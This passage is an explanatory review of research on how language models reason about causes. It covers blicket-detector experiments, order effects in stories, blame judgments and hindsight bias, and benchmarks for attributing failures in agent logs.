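Poor choices of tests explain only part of this. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the program's own results, all of them improved on the both-needed rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on that rule than on the other. Two of the models' written explanations show how the mistakes could arise:

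- GPT-4o claimed that one object had lit the machine by itself when it had not, and concluded that this object was the only blicket.
- DeepSeek-R1 had put seven objects on the machine one after another, and the light came on only with the last. Taking that object off turned the light off again. The model decided that the last object was enough by itself, although it might have needed one of the six already there.

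GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which four-year-olds had reasoned better than adults. Participants first see evidence that a machine needs two objects to light up. They then see new objects. A fails by itself, A and C together light the machine, and nobody tries C alone. If the machine still needs two objects, A must be a blicket. The children usually drew this conclusion, whereas adults and most of the models tended to assume that one object was enough. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models may have picked up this preference from text written by adults.

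More reasoning did not reliably help. With eight objects and the both-needed rule, o3-mini and o4-mini ruled out hypotheses more slowly at higher reasoning effort. GPT-5 nano had improved with effort on the eleven questions, but those questions stated the rules, whereas the machine's rule was hidden. One explanation GX-Chen and colleagues consider is that extra reasoning strengthens a model's existing preference for either-one rules.

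### Sampling and eliminating hypotheses

If models overlook both-needed rules because they rarely think of them, making them list more possibilities should help. GX-Chen and colleagues tried this with the following procedure:

1. Ask the model for several different hypotheses, each written as a short computer program that predicts the light from the objects on the machine.
2. Run each program on all the results so far, and discard any that gets one wrong.
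3. Show the model the remaining hypotheses and ask for a step that would disprove some of them.
4. Repeat, asking for new hypotheses if none remain.
5. Have the model answer the final questions using the hypotheses that are left.

Each of the t distinct hypotheses on the list has a weight of 1/t, however unlikely the model was to generate it, so an either-one rule has no advantage over a both-needed rule that is also on the list. The method worked better when the model began with more hypotheses. With enough of them, it did as well under the both-needed rule as under the either-one rule, even with eight objects.

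The improvement may not come entirely from the sampling. The prompt for hypotheses limited the model to rules under which one blicket, or all of them, must be on the machine, while the ordinary instructions mentioned only "some hidden rule". This hint pointed the model toward the type of rule it tended to miss. The method also had a computer check past results, which prevents mistakes like GPT-4o's misreading of its own tests. Adding only the sentence about possible rules to the ordinary instructions would show how much the hint contributes.

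A later result suggests that naming the rules could matter a good deal. The task in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) defines both rules and asks the agent which one applies. Every agent scored 100 percent on the standard either-one and both-needed versions in every run. The agents' general ability may also have contributed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

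### Adults and newer models choosing their own tests

In the experiments where adults did poorly with both-needed rules, they watched someone else's demonstration. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested whether adults would do better if they could experiment. Each of the 306 participants worked with a machine and four objects under one of the two rules. A third chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. Another third watched the tests and results of a participant from that group. The rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of another participant's tests.

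Under the both-needed rule, 69 percent of people who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the difference must come from how they used it. An investigator who can run tests may therefore reach a better conclusion than one who only reads the log. Among people who proposed tests but saw the results of different tests, only 12 percent succeeded, perhaps because those results did not answer the questions they had in mind.

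Samiei and colleagues then let six models choose their own tests. Each model played 24 games under each rule. The table shows how often people and models identified both the right objects and the right rule:

| | Both needed | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
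| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues put more emphasis on models lagging behind "top" human performers under the both-needed rule, but they define top performers as participants with perfect accuracy, so a model could at best tie them and would fall short with a single mistake. Still, GPT-5's lead over the average adult is less certain than the counts suggest, because its 24 games were six arrangements of blickets, each played four times at a temperature of 0.

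The other five models did much worse under the both-needed rule than under the either-one rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model got every either-one game right but only a third of the both-needed games, so its difficulty was specific to that rule. When models chose the wrong objects, they were usually wrong about only one. This kind of error was less common among people.

GPT-5 was also about as efficient as people. In the both-needed games that it solved, it averaged 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the six "top" performers. The models played only the version in which they chose their own tests, so the experiment can't show whether choosing helped them as it helped people.

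Even the best of these results come from a very small problem. Four objects allow only 16 combinations, and GPT-5 could succeed by trying well over half of them. Twenty possible causes would allow more than a million, so an investigator would have to choose which few to test.

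## How models assign causes and blame when they read a story

Most people who judge an incident read an account of it and never test anything or count cases. The writer of the account has already chosen which events to mention and in what order. Incident reports often open with the damage and work backward, so the first event in the text may be the last in the chain of causes. The account may also contradict what the reader knows about how such incidents usually happen. Language models have had trouble with accounts told out of order and with accounts that contradict prior knowledge, though most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

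### The order of telling

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on sentences about invented events with names like "event10". They drew up a hidden causal network of 100 events and wrote sentences about which events came earlier, without stating any causes. One copy of the model saw only sentences that named the earlier event first ("event3 preceded event8"), while another saw the same information only in sentences that named the later event first ("event8 followed event3").

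The researchers then compared the probabilities each copy gave to three statements: the earlier event caused the later one, the later event caused the earlier one, and neither caused the other. The table shows how often the first statement received the highest probability in each of two wordings, where X is the earlier event.

| Training sentences | "X causes Y" | "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
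| Earlier event named first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Later event named first | 0% | 100% |

The models had learned little more than which event name follows which. The scoring may have exaggerated this, because it used only the probability of the last word in each statement, which was always an event name. Still, larger versions of Llama 2 did no better.

The effect shrank when as few as a tenth of the training sentences used the other order, but the models then began to treat happening first as a sign of being the cause. This is the post hoc fallacy, and the larger models committed it more often. Joshi and colleagues compared the error rate with one third, the rate for guessing among three answers. That benchmark is too strict, because someone who knew that a later event can't cause an earlier one would rule out one answer and, guessing between the other two, choose the causal one half the time.

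These models had learned the order of events during training. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) put the story in the prompt, as an investigator would. They had models write roughly 2,500 short stories, each from a known chain of causes, and focused on GPT-4o's answers. They compared stories told from first cause to last effect with stories told backward. In one backward story, a charity fundraiser happens because of a wine tasting, and the next sentence attributes the wine tasting to an art exhibition. Team members who had not seen the chains recovered the right order from 98 of 100 stories, so the backward stories were not inherently confusing.

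GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories. On the backward stories, it often took the event mentioned first as the cause, and its accuracy fell further as the chains grew longer. Neither chain-of-thought nor worked examples in the prompt helped much. The researchers found the same pattern in stories they assembled from sentences in Wikipedia and other web pages.

Changing the order can also improve reasoning. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that most models committed fewer human-like fallacies on logic problems when given the premises in reverse order. The order of the premises does not affect what follows from them, so this sensitivity to order is also a fault, though a harmless one in that case.

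### When the story contradicts what the model knows

Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories with unlikely causes. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes her happier, and her happiness sharpens her thinking. All these stories told events in the order they happened, so the order of telling could not affect the results.

In a further test, the researchers took causal links from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web, and sorted pairs of events by whether the model considered a link between them atypical. About 5 percent of the relations conflicted with its prior knowledge. Accuracy on 100 stories with such conflicts and 100 without was as follows:

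| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Extracted chain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written sentences, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written sentences, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first arranged all the events in the story into a causal chain, and the researchers read the answer off the chain. Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the chain makes the model attend to the whole story. But much of the gain may come from the format. In a chain, every event causes all the later ones, directly or indirectly, so the model could only get the order wrong and had no way to reject an implausible link. In the backward stories, the advantage disappeared when the model was given both its chain and the story and could answer freely. Extraction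 also brought no clear gain for stories with common causes and common effects, where the order of events doesn't determine every answer. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on those stories than on simple chains, but the drop was much smaller than for stories told backward or with implausible causes.

Whether relying on prior knowledge is wrong depends on the reader's task. The prompts were about the causes in the story, so a model that answered from general knowledge was answering a different question. But an investigator who reads that sleeplessness made an employee cheerful and alert has good reason to doubt the report. There is also reason to doubt some of the web stories. One says that tired workers have accidents in mines and factories, then that accidents are the leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34. A reader could accept both sentences and still question whether they refer to the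 same accidents.

### Similar words, opposite answers

A model may also base its answer on a question's topic without working out the causal structure. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that use the same events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the monsoon causes both higher umbrella sales and traffic jams, but the higher sales don't cause the jams. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. They also measured its accuracy after training on examples with irrelevant text before the reasoning.

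| Network | No training | Trained on answers | Trained on written reasoning | Written reasoning, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 69.9% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Common-effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first two columns to matching by meaning, but the scores don't quite fit that explanation. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would have been wrong almost every time, because the partner question always had the opposite answer. The model trained on answers alone scored about the same as the untrained one, which suggests it had learned very little of any kind. The effect of irrelevant text is better evidence that the model depends on wording, because adding it lowered the model's score by 16 points on average without changing any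 causal relation. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the models an organization would use to investigate an incident.

### The "but for" test

A causal question can be general, such as whether faulty updates cause outages, or about a particular event, such as whether one update caused last night's outage. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* that most tests of models have covered only general questions, although everyday judgments are more often about particular events.

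In law and elsewhere, people usually decide what caused a particular event with the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough by themselves. Suppose the pharmacy's faulty update and its overheated machines were each certain to bring the system down, and both did so at the same moment. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the outage, so under the test neither counts as a cause.

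Zhang and colleagues use a definition from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that extends the test. A set of events caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing those events would have prevented the outcome, provided that certain other facts stayed as they actually were. (The set of facts to hold in place can be empty, which gives the ordinary "but for" test.)
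3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Changing only the update or only the overheating would not have prevented the pharmacy's outage, but changing both would have. The two together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it.

Holding facts fixed matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose the update crashed the system at two, and the broken cooling unit would have shut the machines down at three if they had still been working. They were idle by then, so they never overheated. Under the ordinary test, the update was not a cause, because the pharmacy would have had an outage that night without it. Under the extended definition, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that the machines never overheated. With that fixed, there would have been no outage without the update, so the update was the cause. The cooling failure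 was not, because the outage doesn't depend on it whichever facts are held fixed.

The "but for" test requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Psychologists have recently extended the mutation sampler to such judgments. Older language models had trouble even when the text supplied the judgment. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on statements that one event would not have happened without another. The 7-billion-parameter version then inferred the causal link 28.7 percent of the time, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and larger versions did no better than chance.

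### The cause people single out

An outcome usually has many causes that pass the "but for" test, and people rarely give them equal weight. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is riding it when Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. It would not have broken if either child had stayed off, yet people tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

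Someone who names Billy as the cause can still believe that Suzy was on the horse and that her weight mattered. Explaining away, by contrast, is a judgment about whether a cause was present at all. A model that names only one cause may have estimated all the probabilities correctly and then selected which cause to mention.

Rule-breaking is one of several factors that influence which event people pick as the cause. Zhang and colleagues summarize research showing that people are more likely to pick actions than failures to act, and that they judge someone more harshly if that person knew what harm might follow. When events unfold over time, people tend to pick a later one, unless an earlier event determined how the later ones went.

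### Models and the same stories

Nie and colleagues collected 144 causal stories from 20 psychology papers and gathered 25 yes-or-no answers from people about each one. People split nearly evenly on 46 of the stories, and for these the researchers counted "ambiguous" as the matching answer. GPT-4 agreed with people on 43.1 percent of the stories, the highest score of any model tested, compared with about 35 percent for answering "no" every time.

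People answered "yes" 25 percentage points more often when the event was abnormal. The smallest models didn't show this tendency, while text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, favored abnormal events more strongly than people did. People were more likely to name a broken rule as a cause, such as running in a hallway where running is forbidden, than something merely unusual, such as a man coming home at an odd hour. GPT-4 and an early Claude shared this preference, but text-davinci-003 had the opposite preference. These figures compare averages across stories that different psychologists wrote for different purposes, so the stories with abnormal events may also differ from the others in other ways.

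GPT-4's disagreements with people don't seem to come from misreading the stories. When the researchers asked it to explain ten causal answers that differed from people's, it got the facts of all ten stories right. A much smaller model misstated the facts in eight out of ten.

Zhang and colleagues built a larger test of 1,093 stories. In one, a factory machine breaks down for lack of oil. Janet was supposed to oil it but forgot. Kate, who works in human resources and had no duty to oil it, noticed and did nothing. The test counts "yes" as the right answer to whether Kate's inaction caused the breakdown, so people may name someone as a cause even if that person broke no rule.

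Models that answered directly scored between 55.0 and 64.9 percent. Four people who each judged a sample of 100 stories averaged 65.75 percent. Always answering "yes" would have scored 53.8 percent. The two models designed to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had the lowest scores.

Low scores on this test need not indicate poor reasoning. Each label is the answer most people gave, so a story on which people split 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agreed. A model that strictly applied the "but for" test would say that Suzy helped break the horse, which is true, and could lose a point. Most of the labels are also inherited from earlier stories. GPT-4o produced 930 of the stories by rewriting earlier ones, and each rewrite kept the original label without being tested on people.

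The researchers then had models follow a fixed procedure: list the events, decide whether each was necessary or sufficient and whether it broke a norm or was intended, and apply set rules to reach an answer. This raised GPT-4's score from 63.8 to 71.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 57.1 to 69.7. But the researchers had also used these rules to check the rewritten stories, and the answer to every story matched the rules, so the test favored the procedure. GPT-4's gain from 62.5 to 74.6 percent on the causal questions in an older collection is better evidence, because those answers came from experiments on people.

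### A bias or a way to choose what to fix

Scholars dispute whether a model should agree with people about Billy. The psychologist Mark Alicke sees a bias in the tendency to name rule-breakers as causes. In his view, people who want to blame someone exaggerate how much that person caused. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe think the tendency makes sense, because people look for causes partly to find out what to change. Suzy was using the horse as intended, and it would be safe if she were its only rider, so the obvious remedy is to keep other children off.

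One story that researchers have given models helps separate these views. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. People name the red wire as the cause even though nobody blames a wire, so a wish to blame can't be the whole explanation. But people judge someone who foresaw the harm more harshly than someone who didn't, even if both did the same thing. That fits Alicke's view better, though what a person knew can also affect the choice of remedy, since training helps only those who lacked the knowledge.

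In an investigation, the best answer depends on how the reader will use it. A model that points to the broken rule may serve a manager who wants to prevent a repeat, unless nobody could follow that rule in practice. An insurer dividing the cost of the damage needs to know what each party contributed, and a model that names only the rule-breaker leaves that out. For a related reason, Nie and colleagues report "agreement" rather than "accuracy", since they don't assume that a model should always match people.

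### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who read about an incident know how it ended. In outcome bias, a reader judges a decision by its result instead of what the decision-maker knew at the time. In hindsight bias, the reader thinks the result was easier to foresee than it was. Either bias can make a reasonable decision look negligent.

Early models seemed prone to hindsight effects. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments, first run on people, with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They found that the models tended to exaggerate the effects seen in people. In the experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility, the effects were much larger in the models than in people.

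More recent models showed the opposite of hindsight bias on a different task. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave them 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one version of the prompt, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, it was told that the outcome had occurred but was instructed to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort all gave slightly lower estimates. Based on the upper confidence limits for the change, the average drop was at least 0.3 points in the configuration with the smallest effect and at least 2.4 in the one with the largest.

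The models may have overcorrected. When Jhang removed the instruction to ignore the outcome, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 points, though Gemini's rose by less than 1 point at high effort. The situations are also public, so a model may have known the outcomes before anyone disclosed them. Most importantly for incident reports, the task measured estimates of probability, not judgments of fault. A model could correctly estimate an accident's likelihood and still be too harsh on whoever failed to prevent it, so these results don't show that newer models would do better on the legal experiment.

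*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how models respond when a good decision fails by chance. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools, one more reliable than the other, and a log of at least 180 runs of each tool. A model read about an earlier run in which an agent chose the more reliable tool and it failed, then wrote a lesson for next time. A new session of the same model read the lesson, the full log and the result of the earlier run, and chose a tool.

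One more failure should hardly matter for a tool that has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs, since it lowers the success rate only from 90.0 to 89.6 percent. Yet models in the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they did so only 0.4 percent of the time, even though they had information about the failure in both cases.

The average combines two clearly different groups among the 11 models. In six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, the chance failure influenced the next choice. In three Claude 5.5 models and two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, the effect was small or absent. Most of the effect came from tasks whose logs did not show whether failures were independent. Switching tools in those tasks is partly defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that something is currently wrong. The lesson raised the rate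 of bad choices by about 18 points in those tasks and by 4 in tasks where failures were logged as one-off events.

Part of the effect came from the instruction for writing lessons. After a failure, the instruction was to write recovery procedures, which implied that something needed correcting. When Nakayashiki used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change, the rate of bad choices fell to 3.1 percent. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson barely changed the next choice.

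### Who tells the story

Many incident accounts come from someone who was involved. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes what happened when researchers altered such accounts of conflicts and asked a model to decide who was at fault.

| Original verdict | How often it changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
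| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

Verdicts that blamed a single party were the most stable, particularly when that party was not the narrator. Some changes in verdict were reasonable because the altered story added evidence, such as an admission that the narrator had behaved this way before. The models also responded to tone, blaming narrators more when they criticized themselves or tried to justify themselves. A frank or defensive employee could therefore receive more blame in an investigation than the facts warrant.

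Steering a model toward an emotion can change how it assigns blame, as can the wording of the account. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this by steering models toward anger and giving them stories about negligence, including a workplace safety lapse and a data breach. Anger makes people assign more blame and harsher punishment, and it tended to have the same effect on models when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, the effect was weaker in some models and reversed in others.

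## Finding the cause of real system failures

A system's log includes far more events than a written account of an incident, and the reader has to work out which ones matter. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the component, agent or step responsible for a failure from its record. They mostly study it with logs from AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by searching the web, running code or messaging one another. In these logs every step has a known author, and researchers can sometimes rerun the system to check what would have happened if a step had been different.

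### The first benchmark

Who&When, released in May 2025, has 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Magentic-One, a system with fixed roles designed by people, produced 58 of the logs. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the teams that produced the other 126. Experts read each log and agreed on which agent and which step were responsible for the failure.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of asking a model for the culprit:

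- All at once: the model reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it holds responsible.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The best results were 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. The agent score is the looser measure because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may speak many times in a log, and a model that names the right agent at the wrong step still gets credit.

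The step score was hardly better than chance. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists random guessing at 19.1 percent for the CaptainAgent logs, higher than any of the three ways of asking scored in its comparison. But *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts guessing on the same logs at 11.9 percent.

### Scores on the same logs in 2026

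Scores have since risen a good deal, through both better methods and better models. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, trace how errors spread through a log before it chose a step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, used a related method that also sees the correct answer to the task. Zhao and colleagues simply showed newer models the whole log. The CaptainAgent logs average 8.7 steps and the Magentic-One logs 51.6, so the table separates them:

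| | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, per Liao and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| All at once, per Liao and colleagues | 15.9% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 48.3% |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 50.0% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, best model for each set | 53.2% | 24.1% | | |
| GPT-5.5, all at once | 45.2% | | | |
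| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, all at once | 45.2% to 50.0% | | | |

On the short logs, a newer model with a plain prompt does about as well as an elaborate method built around an older model, but both miss the step that caused the failure about half the time.

The size of the improvement from newer models is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-5 with the plain prompt and got 15.9 percent, far below the 45.2 percent that Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-5.5. One model generation may not account for the whole gap. For example, Zhao and colleagues cut every step to 1,500 characters, which may have made the logs easier to read.

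### What fuller records change

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not what it had read. Suppose an agent gives a wrong answer because another agent's message left out a fact. If the log doesn't show which messages the agent received, a reader can't tell whether it never got the fact or ignored it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably identify the agent at fault from the outputs alone.

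They built a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems: CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which is a single agent that repairs software. Each record includes the inputs to every step, the results from its tools and a description of the system. GPT-4o could look up any part of a record before it answered, and Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see how much each mattered:

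| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description of the system and task | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Giving the model full records nearly doubled its step score, to 30 percent, and letting it re-run parts of the task raised the score to 33 percent. In all these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests, which an investigator may not have. Without that information, its step score on full records fell to 26 percent.

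These results show that missing information causes many of the errors but not most of them, at least for GPT-4o. The model still named the wrong step in 70 percent of cases when it had all the information.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Who&When blames a failure on the earliest error whose correction would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues instead blame the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the system can still recover, so they blame the step where that agent fails to catch it.

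An invented log shows the difference. The pharmacy uses a team of agents to reorder stock:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for last month's sales of an allergy medicine and an order to match |
| 2 | Sales agent | Opens the sales table, which says 40 boxes, and reports 400 |
| 3 | Ordering agent | Drafts an order for 400 boxes |
| 4 | Checking agent | Has the job of comparing the draft with the table, but approves it without looking |
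| 5 | Ordering agent | Automatically sends the approved order, which the supplier refuses to cancel |

Under the first definition, step 2 is responsible, because a correct figure would have led to a correct order. Under the second, step 4 is responsible, because the checking agent could still have corrected the order before approving it, and nothing would have corrected it afterward. So whether the sales agent or the checking agent is blamed depends on the definition, even though nobody disputes the facts in the log.

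The order went wrong only because both agents made mistakes, so each mistake passes the "but for" test. But each definition leaves one of the mistakes out, and someone who read only the verdict would fix only the other.

The definitions also differ when either of two errors would be enough to cause the failure. Suppose the planner had also named the wrong medicine, which no later agent would check. Under the first definition, no step is then responsible, for the same reason that there is no cause under the "but for" test. Under the second, failure was inevitable from step 1.

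Runs with several errors are common. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports an average of 6.2 errors per run on a set of web research tasks and 2.0 on a set of customer-service conversations, though some of those errors may have been harmless.

Wang and colleagues extend the first definition to such cases. If no single correction would make the run succeed, the responsible step is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In their example, agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12 an assistant made up a solution, and the team gave the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues hold step 12 responsible, but they used a model to predict the effect of each correction and did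 not re-run the system. If the assistant had received complete definitions, it might not have made anything up, and then step 8 would be the responsible step under the original definition.

The word "inevitable" is also a problem, because Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires every possible continuation to fail. Language models act partly at random, so an agent might happen to notice and correct its own mistake at almost any point before the end. Taken literally, the definition would therefore shift the blame toward the last steps of many logs. Their annotators presumably asked when recovery had become unrealistic, which is a matter of degree.

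### Harmless errors and visible symptoms

Researchers describe two main ways in which models choose the wrong step. The first, which Wang and colleagues call "shallow attribution", is blaming a minor slip that the system could easily recover from. For example, if the pharmacy's sales agent had mistyped the name of the sales table and then corrected it, a model might wrongly blame the typo. The second is mistaking a symptom for the cause, as a model would if it blamed step 5, where the unwanted order went out. Liao and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which a step merely passes on an earlier error, as step 3 does.

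Harmless errors are common. *VERSE* (2026) inserted 3,868 single faults into successful runs, then replayed the runs. Only 1,382 of the faults, about 36 percent, made the run fail. A model that blames the first error it notices will therefore often blame one that made no difference.

*Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could distinguish failures caused by the agent from failures caused by a defect in the task. The weaker models attributed too many failures to the task. That error would clear an agent that deserved blame, whereas shallow attribution blames an agent for the wrong act.

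### Restarting failed runs from the middle

To learn how often models make these mistakes, researchers need to know where each run really went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this directly for a coding agent that repairs bugs in real software:

1. Take a failed run and rebuild the computer's exact state after a given step.
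2. Let the agent continue from there, many times over, with the number of steps it had left.
3. Count how often it succeeds. The share of successes is the agent's chance of success at that point.
4. Repeat this for other steps, and look for the place where the chance falls.

In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when it made an ordinary-looking search for files and turned to the wrong part of the program.

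The researchers did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run. All the runs came from tasks that the agent solved only in some attempts, because a task it never solves has no step at which it loses its chance of success. Four OpenAI models read each log and named the first mistake. The next table compares their 188 answers with the step where the chance of success fell most. The "point of no return" is where the agent's chance of success stays so low that the researchers can be 95 percent confident it is below 15 percent.

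| Where the named step fell | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the largest fall | 67 |
| At the largest fall | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |
| No mistake named | 26 |

For 107 of the 162 named steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A second, weaker agent gave similar results. Restarting at the step a model had named would have slightly lowered the first agent's expected success rate.

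Shen and colleagues report that 81 percent of the steps models named as the cause were symptoms, but they count any step without a measured fall in the chance of success as a symptom, even if it came before the trouble began. Only 3 of 138 named steps were within one step of the first visible sign of failure, such as an error message, so models seem to blame harmless steps more often than the first visible symptom. Models also favored edits to the program, which made up 31 percent of the steps they named but only 6 percent of the steps where the chance of success fell most. The agent had usually adopted a wrong idea earlier, while it was still reading.

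These figures overstate the models' errors somewhat. The researchers checked most named steps with as few as 16 continuations on either side, and a check that small would miss a real fall in the chance of success from 50 to 40 percent about a third of the time. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step of the largest fall only 28 percent of the time, so a reader of the log can't be expected to pick the same step as the procedure often. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss.

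Another problem is that the prompt asked for the first mistake, but the step that causes a run to fail may not be a mistake. An agent that chooses between two equally promising files and opens the wrong one is unlucky. An investigator would want to know that this choice led to the failure, but would have no reason to blame the agent for it. An agent can also make a mistake that doesn't cause a failure. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each named a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and those may have been real mistakes.

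A software engineer who labeled 30 of the failed runs had similar trouble. The chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers checked. The engineer was much less likely to see mistakes in successful runs, and named one in only 1 of the 10.

### Finding the slow part of a service

An outage in an online service leaves a record that is harder to read than one left by a team of agents. It contains measurements from many components instead of written messages, and no entry gives the purpose of a component's actions. The first alarm may also come from somewhere other than the source of the failure, such as a pharmacy's payment page that depends on overheating machines elsewhere.

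*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tests agents on a related problem, making a working service respond faster, which requires finding the component that slows down the rest. The agents scored zero in 982 trials. In 48.7 percent of these, their changes worked correctly but did not make the service faster. For one model, GLM, the share was 67.6 percent. The researchers conclude that agents can write sound code but have trouble finding what makes a service slow.

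That reading is reasonable, but the figures don't prove it, because an agent could also find the right component and fail to improve it enough to matter. The share also varied between services. It was about two thirds in one and four fifths in another, while failures in some others more often came from changes that broke something. If an agent did change the wrong component, it made the same kind of mistake as a model that names a harmless step, because it found a flaw and treated it as the cause. In a real outage caused by overheating machines, such an agent might spend an hour improving the payment page.

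### Long logs, missing inputs and disagreement

A low score on these benchmarks can have causes other than poor causal reasoning. Zhao and colleagues note that a record with too little information can lead to the same low score as a weak method. Logs can also be too long for a model to read well, and the experts who supply the correct answers may disagree.

Log length is the easiest of these factors to overrate. Wang and colleagues report that earlier methods fell from about 15 percent accuracy on logs of 10 steps to almost zero on logs of nearly 100. But the accuracy of guessing falls from 10 percent to 1 percent over the same range, so much of that decline would occur even if models were no worse at judging long logs than short ones. Liao and colleagues' method scored about two and a half times the rate for guessing on the short logs and almost eight times the rate on the long ones.

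The position of the error can matter as much as the length of the log. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One records, the model found 8 percent of the responsible steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 52 percent of those in the last third. An early planning error may show no effect until much later, while the evidence of a late error is usually nearby. This looks like a failure to trace an effect back to its cause, but a model that gave more weight to recent text would produce the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in the other two systems.

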